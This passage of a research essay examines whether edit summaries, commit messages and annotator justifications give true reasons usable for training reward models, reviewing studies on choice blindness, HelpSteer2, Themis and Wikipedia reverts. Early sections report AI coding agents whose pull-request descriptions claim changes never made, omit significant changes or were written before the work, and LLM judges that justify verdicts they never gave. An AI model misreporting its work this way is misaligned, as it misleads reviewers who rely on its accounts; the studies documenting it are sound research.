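A commit message can also misdescribe the change. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a benchmark for detecting such mismatches, has a language model check whether a message describes the actual changes, names the right files, gives the right scope, omits anything important, or contains false information. A model could make nearly all of these checks without considering why the programmer made the change.

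AI coding agents also describe the changes they make, and some of their descriptions are wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, analysed 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a description for reviewers. A program scored how well each description matched the code:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

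It flagged any pull request that scored below 0.61. If a description mentions tests but the agent changed no test files, the file-type score can fall to 0, which caps the total at 0.6, just below the threshold.

The program flagged 1.7% of the pull requests, ranging from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The overall rate is probably an underestimate, because in a hand-labelled sample the program found only 55% of the clear mismatches, while 26% of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. Gong and colleagues also classified 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description included changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or generic text.

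Developers accepted 80.0% of the unflagged pull requests but only 28.3% of the flagged ones, and just 3.4% of those flagged from Copilot. Gong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that bad descriptions undermine trust, but unfinished work could explain much of it. They advise reviewers to look for empty changes and for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some agents wrote the description before doing the work.

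In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that agents' commit messages were on average slightly more similar in meaning to the code than human ones, at 0.72 against 0.68. Agents scored slightly lower than humans when describing a whole pull request, at 0.86 against 0.88. A higher score may not mean a better message, because a message scores well by repeating the change, and a reason from outside the code could lower its score.

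Agents write much longer messages than people do. In *Agent or Human?* (2026), the typical message by the agent Claude Code has 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages in the same projects. *Lore* (2026) argues that an agent's message usually just summarizes the change, which a reader could see anyway. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) seems to contradict this, since 70.4% of the 2,823 messages it examines include both what changed and why. Both could be right if the agent infers the reason from the code, because the stated reason would then add no information.

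A developer can't use reviewers' acceptance to select messages that give good reasons, because reviewers can accept good code with a poor explanation. Better messages did not consistently raise acceptance in that study, and *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that Codex had the lowest message quality despite a high acceptance rate.

Recent commit histories therefore contain many fluent reasons that no person wrote. Training a reward model on these reasons would be much like training it on machine-written rationales, except that some agents had access to the user's request and could repeat a human reason from it. A developer who wants reasons written by people would need to detect and remove agents' messages or use only commits from before coding agents became common.

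## Studies of whether stated reasons are true and shared

An editor who writes "rm promo wording" about the museum sentence may not know what prompted the change. Or they may know they made it because they dislike the museum, but give a reason that other editors will accept. Or the promotional tone may have been the true reason, but most other editors would have cared more about the missing source. The summary describes the edit correctly in all these cases, so a program that compared the summary with the edit would not detect these problems. Most of the evidence on them comes from psychology experiments and paid annotators, not from Wikipedia.

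### People who do not know their own reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their own judgments. In one of their experiments, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They described differences they believed they had seen, and nobody mentioned position.

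Identical stockings are an extreme case, because people had no real difference in quality to report. The experiment also shows the effect of position only for the group as a whole. Some people who chose the rightmost pair would have chosen it wherever it lay, and the results can't show which ones.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) write that the earlier article is perhaps the most cited recent work in consciousness studies, yet no research programme had continued it. They offer their own method, called choice blindness, as a remedy. In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), people chose which of two faces they found more attractive. On some trials the researchers secretly swapped the faces, then asked people to explain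 why they had chosen the one they had rejected. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

According to a report by the British Psychological Society, people's explanations of swapped choices were as emotional, detailed and confident as their explanations of real ones. A developer therefore couldn't remove the invented reasons by looking for hesitant or vague wording. Johansson told the society's digest that later interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed something odd but were too polite to mention it.

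The effect has held up in other settings, though its size varies. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions, and reports that earlier studies found the effect even after accounting for attention, engagement and social pressure. Wu reports that people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the subject was moral attitudes, probably because they already had opinions on it. Wu also cites a 2025 study of pupil size that suggests some people register a swap without reporting it.

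### A choice-blindness test with AI responses

Wu ran the same kind of test on the task that produces preference pairs. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of the choices, participants saw only the selected response on a new page and were asked to justify their choice. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that labeled it as their choice.

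People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Eleven of the 50 people made all 18 objections. Language models then sorted the justifications by which response they were about, and a person checked the results.

| Basis of the justification | Trials | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant noticed the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% | A remark about details of Columbus's plans, which only that response contained |
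| The swapped response | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant chose an answer that explains why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. This justification is wrong about both the participant's motive and the text, so a judge trained on it would learn to call a factual error accurate.

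Although 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, many of the reasons people gave still fitted the response they had really chosen. This was true of 69 (62%) of the 111 unnoticed cases where the justification was specific enough to trace, even though the other response was on the screen. These people apparently remembered something they had liked, though that doesn't prove it had caused their choice. The line between the categories is also uncertain, since a second round of review reclassified 13 of the justifications first traced to the swapped response.

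The participants may also have had weak preferences. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Annotation platforms often keep both responses visible, which would make a swap much easier to spot. Wu also treats the result as a threat to preference labels, but the participants chose before the swap, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the reasons than about the labels.

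Language models used as judges can have the same problem. Wu asked 15 models to choose between responses, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. When the model's first answer contained only a verdict, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models became significantly more likely to accept the false statement, while six still almost never did. Some judges can evidently justify whichever verdict they are told they gave.

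Editors are in a better position than Wu's participants because they made the change themselves, usually moments before writing the summary, and can still compare the two versions. An editor who deleted "world-renowned" surely knows they meant to delete it. They may be less reliable about why the word bothered them or which of several changes mattered most.

### People who give a more acceptable reason

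Nine of Wu's participants described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not objected to any swap during the task. If they noticed at the time, they knowingly justified a choice they had not made because the page prompted them for a justification.

Paid annotators also know which reasons their employer wants. The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, amount to a list of acceptable reasons. Annotators were to rank responses by how well they followed instructions, then by correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. They were to prefer the shorter response if two tied on everything else, and if a question contained a false premise, the response that challenged it.

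Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had a language model check what the justifications discussed. By its count, 77.5% discussed helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% mentioned a match with the user's views or writing style. Yet Sharma and colleagues (2023), whose list of features the researchers used, had found that such qualities substantially influence people's preferences.

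The researchers take the low figures as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. However, the figures would also be low if annotators preferred a response for its friendliness or flattery but cited its correctness, or if the two responses seldom differed in friendliness or flattery.

Comparing the stated reasons with the features that predict the choices could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one response that is clearly friendlier but otherwise no better, and annotators choose the friendlier one 600 times. Without any preference for friendliness, they would choose it about 500 times, so friendliness decided roughly 100 choices. If only 14 justifications mention friendliness, most of its influence is missing from the stated reasons. If annotators instead choose the friendlier response only about 500 times, the guidelines probably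 worked.

Even a large gap wouldn't show whether annotators were hiding tone's influence or unaware of it. Researchers could ask some of them privately, with no consequences for their pay, whether tone had affected their choice. Those who knew it had would then be more likely to admit it.

HelpSteer2-Preference doesn't report such a comparison, but its annotators slightly preferred the second response, possibly for a reason they didn't state. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may have favoured what they read last. The latter would resemble the result of the stockings experiment, since hardly anyone would justify a choice by saying that the response came second.

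### Comparing explanations with choices

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find features that predict choices without naming them in advance. They convert each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks these differences into separate features, learns 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active in any pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

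The researchers compared these features with people's explanations in the Community Alignment dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries, and 44% of them include a written explanation. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the explanation matched any of the four active features, and it found a match in 60.4% of cases. When it checked four random inactive features instead, it found a match in 33.3%.

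The second figure shows that the matching was lenient. If an explanation with no real match has a 33.3% chance of appearing to match, then about 41% of the explanations really matched (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.333 ≈ 0.60). Movva and colleagues found the raw result of about 60% surprisingly high, given that explanations are often brief and people struggle to describe their own reasoning.

However, an active feature is only a difference between the two responses, which may not have influenced the choice. Someone who rejected a travel plan because it stressed sustainability might write that the other plan was more practical. If the plans also differed in practicality, the explanation would count as a match. The result therefore shows that many explanations describe real differences, but not that they give the true reason for the choice.

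The same data would allow a stricter test. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainable and eco-friendly options were 34 percentage points less likely to win, while those that offered concrete steps and activities were 17 points more likely to win. Researchers could check whether people mention each feature in their explanations about as often as its correlation with their choices would suggest. A feature that is strongly correlated with choices but rarely mentioned might be an unstated reason, though it may not have caused those choices.

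### Edit summaries in disputes and vandalism

No published count of deliberately false edit summaries seems to exist. Šakota and colleagues' sample doesn't provide one, and it leaves out edits related to reverts, which are frequent in disputes and vandalism, where deception is probably most common. The editors who mistook preset summaries for attempts to hide vandalism evidently considered such attempts plausible, which is indirect evidence that deception happens.

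Editors, including vandals, have a motive to write reassuring summaries, since unexplained edits are more likely to be reverted. But every summary stays in the public history beside the change it describes, and volunteers called patrollers check new edits. If a vandal inserts an insult and writes "fixed typo", anyone who compares the two versions can see that the summary is false. A language model could also check summaries against edits, much as models check commit messages against code in CodeFuse-CommitEval.

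Public scrutiny does less to keep editors honest about their motives. An editor who deletes a sentence because it criticizes a politician may write "trim", and the sentence may well have been long. Other editors can check that the text is shorter, but not why the editor shortened it. Scrutiny may even encourage such summaries, because an editor who expects objections has good reason to cite an accepted standard.

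An editor's other edits can help show whether a summary gives the full reason for a change. Suppose an editor has removed 30 of 40 promotional phrases from articles about one museum's rivals, but only 2 of 40 from articles about that museum. "Rm promo wording" is then probably not the whole explanation, even if each summary is accurate. A program could look for such patterns, although editors also specialize in certain topics for innocent reasons.

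An editor's hidden motive matters more when a reward model is meant to predict people's choices than when it is meant to learn an encyclopedia's standards. Predicting choices requires training on the real causes, including the unflattering ones, but a good reason is useful for learning standards even when it was not the editor's own. For example, "world-renowned" is promotional whether or not the editor who removed it dislikes the museum. Edits that the stated standard doesn't support are harmful for learning standards. If an editor removes well-sourced criticism and writes "trim", a reward model trained on that edit is taught that the article is better without the criticism because it is shorter. Other editors may restore the text, so excluding edits that are soon reverted would remove some of these examples.

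### Whether other people would give the same reason

A sincere and accurate reason can still be unusual. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour jokes and informal language, while annotators for two other datasets prefer responses without them. "It's funnier" could therefore be a true reason for choosing a response in one group and for rejecting it in the other.

People often disagree even about which text is better. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement on which text was better and by how much had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments per task and dropped tasks that remained disputed or tied. Much of that rise is automatic because the procedure removes disagreement.

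The creative-writing test in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* had a similar loss. Three annotators judged each of 350 items, and the researchers removed the items on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207 (59%). The annotators probably disagreed about which text was better rather than why, because a language model later merged their reasons and resolved conflicts among them. If the researchers kept only unanimous verdicts, and each verdict named one of the two texts, pairs of annotators agreed about 73% of the time on average (0.59 + 0.41/3).

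Agreement on a verdict doesn't imply agreement on the reasons. In one example from the paper, a user asks about an episode of the television series *Continuum*, and GPT-5 has turned three evaluators' comments into four criticisms. In the comments as printed, which are abridged, each criticism comes from only one evaluator:

- One evaluator objected to an irrelevant detail about a character's father, and to an invented investigation into mysterious deaths.
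- Another objected to an unsupported claim about debt collection.
- The last found one response confusing and repetitive.

The evaluators would score 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4 for rationale consistency against the merged list, an average of 0.33. The best language models score about 0.4 across the whole benchmark. One abridged example can't establish a human average, but it suggests that 0.4 may be close to what a person would achieve. Researchers could measure the human average by comparing each evaluator's reasons with a list merged from the other two evaluators' comments. This would also show how much of the difference between a judge and its human reference is error and how much is ordinary variation between people.

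*R-Align* responds to such variation by arguing that strong models converge on the same reasons, and its results allow a partial test of this. Gemini-3-Pro summarized some of the reference reasons from human comments and wrote others from the label alone. If models converge on the reasons people give, they should match both kinds of reference about equally well. The table shows how often each judge's correct verdicts came with a reason that didn't match the reference.

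| Judge | References from human comments (HelpSteer3) | References from Gemini alone (PPE-Preference) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5-thinking | 12.5% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-thinking | 29.5% | 26.2% |

All five models match Gemini's reasons more often than the human reasons, although their verdicts are less accurate on PPE-Preference. The differences are only three to five points, and the datasets differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the models partly converge on each other's reasons. DeepSeek's result is a more direct problem for the argument, because its verdicts on HelpSteer3 are almost as accurate as Gemini-3-Pro's (77.5% against 78.1%), but its reasons fail to match about five times as often.

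Gemini was also instructed to write as a "single, omniscient judge" and to side with evaluators who pointed out objective errors over those who expressed personal taste. This removed much of the human disagreement before the check, which measures only whether a judge identified the decisive factors. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which also uses HelpSteer3, counts every human reason and finds that even the best models miss more than half. Strong models may therefore often agree with people on the main reason but overlook most of the others.

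Agreement among models can also hide disagreement among people. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people within each country differed widely in the values they preferred in a response. The English answers of 21 language models were much more alike, and the values they expressed covered only 41% of people's preferences. The study compared answers, not reasons for judging them.

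Researchers could use Community Alignment to measure directly how often people who chose the same response gave the same reason, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. If explanations are spread evenly, each of these sets has four or five, which makes more than 11,000 in total.

Wikipedia's written policies probably make editors' stated reasons more alike, just as guidelines do for annotators. Edit histories offer a way to check this. When one editor makes a change, a second undoes it and a third restores it, the first and third may have explained the same improvement. If the first wrote "rm promo wording" and the third wrote "restore sourced figure", both summaries could be true of the museum edit, and a reward model trained on only one would miss the other reason the edit was better.

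## Studies that train on edits and their summaries

A direct test of edit summaries would train one reward model on edit pairs with their real summaries and another on the same pairs without the summaries. No published experiment seems to have done this. WikiPrefs has the data for such a test, since it includes the editors' comments. Chakrabarty and colleagues added rationales to professional writers' edits, but a language model wrote those rationales. The closest experiment uses software commits, and its reward model is given the purpose of each change instead of the commit message.

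### Commits sorted by purpose

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained scalar reward models to score code on five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Of their 350,000 pairs of code samples, 126,586 come from commits, with the code after the commit as the preferred version.

Paul and colleagues first discarded commits whose messages had ten characters or fewer, which would remove "tweaks" and "ce". They also discarded longer messages that said little, such as "various updates". They then searched for terms that suggest a criterion, such as "dead code" for readability or "sql injection" for security, and used the results to train a classifier for each criterion, which found more commits. Finally, several language models read the old code, the new code and the message, and rated from 1 to 5 how much the change improved the code on that criterion.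 The prompt included a warning that the message might not describe the change accurately. Paul and colleagues also dropped changes with several purposes, which would exclude the museum edit.

The reward model's input never includes the message. For 65% of the training pairs, the input includes an instruction that names the one relevant criterion. For another 20%, the instruction lists all five criteria, and the remaining 15% have no instruction. Paul and colleagues also trained a version without any criteria. The table shows the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter models on about 8,900 test pairs.

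| Training | Test | Overall | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | No criteria | 87.9 | 90.6 | 80.8 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 91.9 |
| With criteria | All five listed | 88.2 | 90.9 | 81.1 | 92.0 | 82.5 | 91.4 |
| With criteria | Relevant one named | 89.8 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

Naming the relevant criterion in both training and testing raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and by 4 points for readability, the criterion most like copy-editing. When the test instruction instead listed all five criteria, the gain was only 0.3 points, or about 25 pairs. Training on the purpose of each change therefore barely helped unless the test instruction also named the relevant criterion.

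Sorting edits by the reasons given in their summaries could let a developer train a reward model that scores neutrality and sourcing separately, but it might do little for a single score of overall quality. The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of programmers' commit messages, because most of the code pairs came from sources other than commits.

Two extra loss terms contributed more than the criteria did. One trained the model to predict the preferred code word by word, and the other penalized large rewards. Without them, overall accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.2%. Generic stabilizers had also done at least as well as human reasons in the driving experiment.

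Training a separate model for each criterion worked less well than training one model on all the pairs. A model trained only on readability pairs was right on 71.1% of the readability tests, compared with 86.1% for the model trained on all the pairs. Paul and colleagues infer that training on one criterion helps a model judge the others, though the separate models also had fewer pairs to learn from.

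### Summary keywords as labels

In *Automatically Labeling Low Quality Content on Wikipedia*, Asthana, Tobar Thommel and colleagues (2021) used edits to find sentences that need a citation, a more neutral tone or clarification. If an editor improved a sentence in one of these ways, the old sentence became an example of the problem. Sentences from featured articles, which have passed an extensive review, served as examples without these problems.

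A rule for each category decided which edits counted:

- Citation: the edit adds a reference.
- Neutrality: the summary contains "POV" (point of view) or "pointy", and the edit changes one line without adding or removing citations, links or templates.
- Clarification: the edit inserts at most ten words and deletes at most five, again without touching citations, links or templates.

Only the neutrality rule uses the summary. It would miss the museum edit for two separate reasons, since "rm promo wording" contains neither keyword and the edit adds a citation.

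Nine experienced Wikipedia editors labelled 434 edits without seeing the summaries. At least three editors judged each edit, and Asthana and colleagues put the edit in a category if at least one of them had chosen it. The last column of the table, calculated from the published percentages, shows how much the rule changes the odds that an edit belongs to the category.

| Rule | Selected edits that belong to the category | All sampled edits that belong to it | Change in odds |
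|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 94% | 24% | × 50 |
| Neutrality | 70% | 41% | × 3.4 |
| Clarification | 73% | 75% | × 0.9 |

The clarification rule's 73% is slightly below the 75% that picking edits at random would have given. The citation rule works very well because a reference is visible in the text. For neutrality, the keyword and the other conditions together multiply the odds by 3.4, an estimate based on only about 43 edits. This is close to the factor of 3.2 in the earlier invented example of noisy summaries.

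The editors hardly agreed about neutrality. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.59 for citations, 0.17 for clarifications and 0.02 for neutrality. A standard that needs only one vote is therefore lenient. The result could mean that the summary records something other people can't see in the edit, and three of the editors did remark that some edits required knowledge of the topic. It could also mean that each editor understands "neutral" differently, in which case the summary records a personal opinion.

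### Why a code can work as a label

"POV" is a poor explanation, because a reader of the museum edit couldn't tell from it whether "stunning" or the missing source was the problem. To work as a label, it only has to appear more often on one kind of edit than on others, since a model can work out the details by comparing thousands of examples.

Suppose "stunning" appears in 10% of biased sentences and 1% of neutral ones, and 30% of the sentences labeled "biased" are really neutral. The word will then appear in 7.3% of the sentences labeled "biased" (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1%) and 1% of the others. The wrong labels weaken the signal without hiding it, but a model trained to write explanations doesn't have this protection against them.

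More examples reduce random errors but not systematic ones. The neutrality set has 185,000 sentences, and a small neural network trained on part of it reached an F1 score of 0.83 on the rest. But all the neutral examples came from featured articles, whose sentences tend to be longer than those in weaker articles. The network could have learned to recognize sentences from polished articles rather than neutral sentences.

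A harder test set avoids this problem. Hube and colleagues had collected 5,000 sentences from edits with "POV" in the summary, and crowdworkers labeled only 1,843 of them as biased. On this set, the network's F1 score was 0.56, only slightly above the 0.54 it would have scored by calling every sentence biased.

The crowdworkers may have been the ones who were wrong. One of the researchers, who also edits Wikipedia, checked five sentences the crowdworkers had considered neutral and found problems in four. In one, the author had speculated about a motive without naming a source. Five sentences is a very small sample, but if the editors who wrote "POV" were usually right, the network was right to flag most of the set.

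Asthana and colleagues also trained their network separately on labels from edits and labels from crowdworkers. Tested on a mix of Hube and colleagues' biased sentences and sentences from featured articles, it scored 0.82 with the edit labels and 0.79 with the crowdworkers'. The edit-labelled training set was 57 times as large, so the edit labels' advantage is mainly that they are so cheap to collect.

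Edit pairs would remove the featured-article shortcut, because both versions come from the same article. Suresh and colleagues used neutrality keywords in this way. Asthana and colleagues describe work by Yang and colleagues (2017) that sorted edits into more categories, based on intention, including copy-editing, clarification, simplification and fighting vandalism. This method can give one edit several labels, which suits edits like the museum one better than a single keyword does.

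### Summaries as instructions

A summary can also serve as an instruction to a model. Given version A of the museum sentence and the summary "rm promo wording", the model learns to write version B. Šakota and colleagues cite two earlier projects, by Faltings and colleagues (2021) and Schick and colleagues (2022), that used edits and their summaries to build datasets for step-by-step text generation. Schick and colleagues named their model PEER.

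Developers of code models have since done something similar on a much larger scale. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes training on 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories, about 100 billion tokens. The model reads the commit message, a description of the project and the five most relevant files, then predicts which files change and how.

Missing reasons matter less when summaries are used as instructions. "Added artist" doesn't explain why the article is better, but it works as an instruction. Training on such instructions also teaches the model what editors' abbreviations mean, which a reward model would need to know before it could learn from them. Hase and Bansal's models failed partly because their training hadn't taught them what the explanations meant. However, a model can learn to follow "rm promo wording" without learning that removing promotional wording improves the article. With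 enough examples, it would follow "add promo wording" just as readily.

### Edits without stated reasons

Several groups have trained models on human edits alone, and summaries would have to improve on their results. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) treats a corrected machine translation as preferred over the original. The best results came from first training the model to imitate the corrections and then training it on the pairs. The paper describes these preferences as reliable by construction, because the editor deliberately improves an existing translation.

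An edit reliably records the editor's own preference, but other people may not share it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested whether they do, using summaries of longer texts. The researchers asked some people to improve existing summaries and others to compare the two versions without knowing which had been edited. The table also shows how often a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the edited version higher.

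| Edited version is | People prefer it | Reward model prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 86.8% |

Even when edits were made only to improve the text, another reader did not prefer the edited version in 11% to 24% of cases. Paid labellers made these edits, so the figures for Wikipedia could be quite different. If they are similar, a developer could use them to set the target probability q in the calibration loss described earlier. A model with no other information about the edit would then learn a score gap of 1.16 for a shortening edit and 2.05 for a lengthening one, whereas the ordinary loss would keep widening both gaps.

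The reward model came within two points of people on longer versions but fell almost 13 points short on shorter ones. It had apparently learned to undervalue good cuts. Edit histories contain many deliberate cuts, so even without summaries they could supply the pairs that such a model lacks.

An edit also shows which words changed, which an ordinary preference label does not. In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) use this information in a method called SALT, which aligns a model's summary with the human-edited version word by word. Training then raises the probability of some words and lowers that of others, such as those the editor removed. On human edits, including edits of medical summaries, SALT did better than DPO, which compares the two versions only as whole texts.

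Yao and colleagues also made artificial edits by treating existing reference summaries as edited versions of the model's output. At first, 45.6% of the words or word fragments differed between the two. To keep training stable, they processed the pairs until only 19.1% differed, which lost 21.4% of the data.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) makes a more general case for training on pairs of responses with small differences. It uses a language model to improve a response with as few changes as possible, then trains on both versions. In its experiments, training on high-quality responses could make a model worse if the pairs differed in several uncontrolled ways. Small human edits have much the same advantage as these revisions and the counterfactual film reviews, but they leave little for a summary to explain. Summaries should matter most for medium-sized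 edits, where several things changed but one reason still explains the improvement.

### Reverted edits and reverts

Edit histories also contain edits that made the text worse. Suppose a vandal replaces a good sentence with an insult and another editor restores it. A program that always prefers the later version will extract two contradictory pairs from this:

loss = −log σ(gap) − log σ(−gap)

Here the gap is the good sentence's score minus the insult's. The loss is lowest when this gap is zero, so the reward model would learn to score the two equally. If the program leaves out the vandal's edit and keeps the revert, the remaining pair has the right label.

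Most researchers discard more than that. Šakota and colleagues removed both reverted edits and the reverts themselves. Asthana and colleagues left out reverts and any edit that another editor undid within two days and 15 further edits. Paul and colleagues kept only commits that project maintainers had accepted and nobody had reverted. All three choices make sense for the studies' purposes.

Reverts are useful for training a reward model because they record an explicit preference. The editor has seen both versions and chosen the earlier one, much as an annotator does. The editor also has to justify undoing someone else's work, so the summary often names a fault in the rejected version, which is the form of reason that the Qwen team's method requires. Some of these faults, such as "unsourced" or "promotional", apply to thousands of other sentences, while others, such as "the cited article doesn't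 say this", can't be checked from the two versions alone. A developer would want to keep the reasons that apply widely, and could still use the other reverts as preference labels without their reasons.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* reports the one large experiment with reverts. It used only reverts of suspected vandalism and, from each page, only the sections that had changed. Pretraining a preference model on the resulting pairs helped it learn more from a small number of human comparisons, even on tasks with little obvious connection to vandalism, including judging summaries and answering ethical questions. Pairs from Stack Exchange and Reddit, which have votes instead of reasons, also helped, so the result doesn't show that the edit summaries caused the improvement.

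The researchers turned each pair into two judgments, in which the model had to prefer the tag "GOOD" over "BAD" before the better text and "BAD" over "GOOD" before the worse one. Across datasets, this raised later accuracy by about 5 points with 500 human comparisons and 2 points with 5,000. They suggest that a detailed ranking learned from one source can conflict with the next source, while a rough division into good and bad is easier to adapt. This is encouraging for edit summaries, which sort edits into rough categories more reliably than they rank them.

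The researchers also removed citations, links and tables from the text. The same cleaning would have removed the footnote from version B of the museum sentence, so a summary such as "add source" would have described a change that was missing from the model's input.

Reverts are also imperfect evidence of which version is better. In a dispute, two editors may each revert the other several times, and the last revert shows who persisted longest. A developer could drop any passage that changed back and forth more than once from the training data, or treat the disagreement as evidence that the preference is uncertain.

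### Filtering and rewriting noisy summaries

A developer can either discard bad summaries or have a language model rewrite them. Paul and colleagues discarded commits with poor messages or mixed purposes, but their ablations don't include a model trained on unfiltered commits, so the benefit of the filtering is unknown.

The best evidence for rewriting summaries comes from Edisum, which did better when trained on GPT-3.5's summaries than on the editors' own. But Edisum was learning to write summaries rather than judge outputs, and it still gave correct reasons less often than editors did. This kind of rewriting produces cleaner text but loses some of the reasons, which are the part a reward model needs. GPT-5's rewriting of the HelpSteer3 comments is a better example to follow because it kept to the evaluators' own criticisms.

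Work on code review offers a way to measure whether a comment is useful. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) trains a model to write review comments and rewards it when a comment makes the correct fix easier for a second model to produce. The same idea could score edit summaries:

usefulness = log P(new text | old text, summary) − log P(new text | old text)

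Suppose a model assigns version B of the museum sentence a log-probability of −40 given only version A. If adding the summary "tweaks" leaves this at −40 and adding "rm promo wording" instead raises it to −34, the summaries score 0 and 6. A filter based on this score would correctly drop "tweaks" and keep "rm promo wording".

However, the score rewards a summary for describing the change completely, which adds nothing because the reward model already has both texts as input. A summary that quoted version B would raise the log-probability almost to 0 and score nearly 40 without giving any reason for the edit. A better filter would test each summary on other edits. If the summary "rm promo wording" helps a model predict which version of an unrelated sentence will survive, it contains a reason that applies beyond the original edit.
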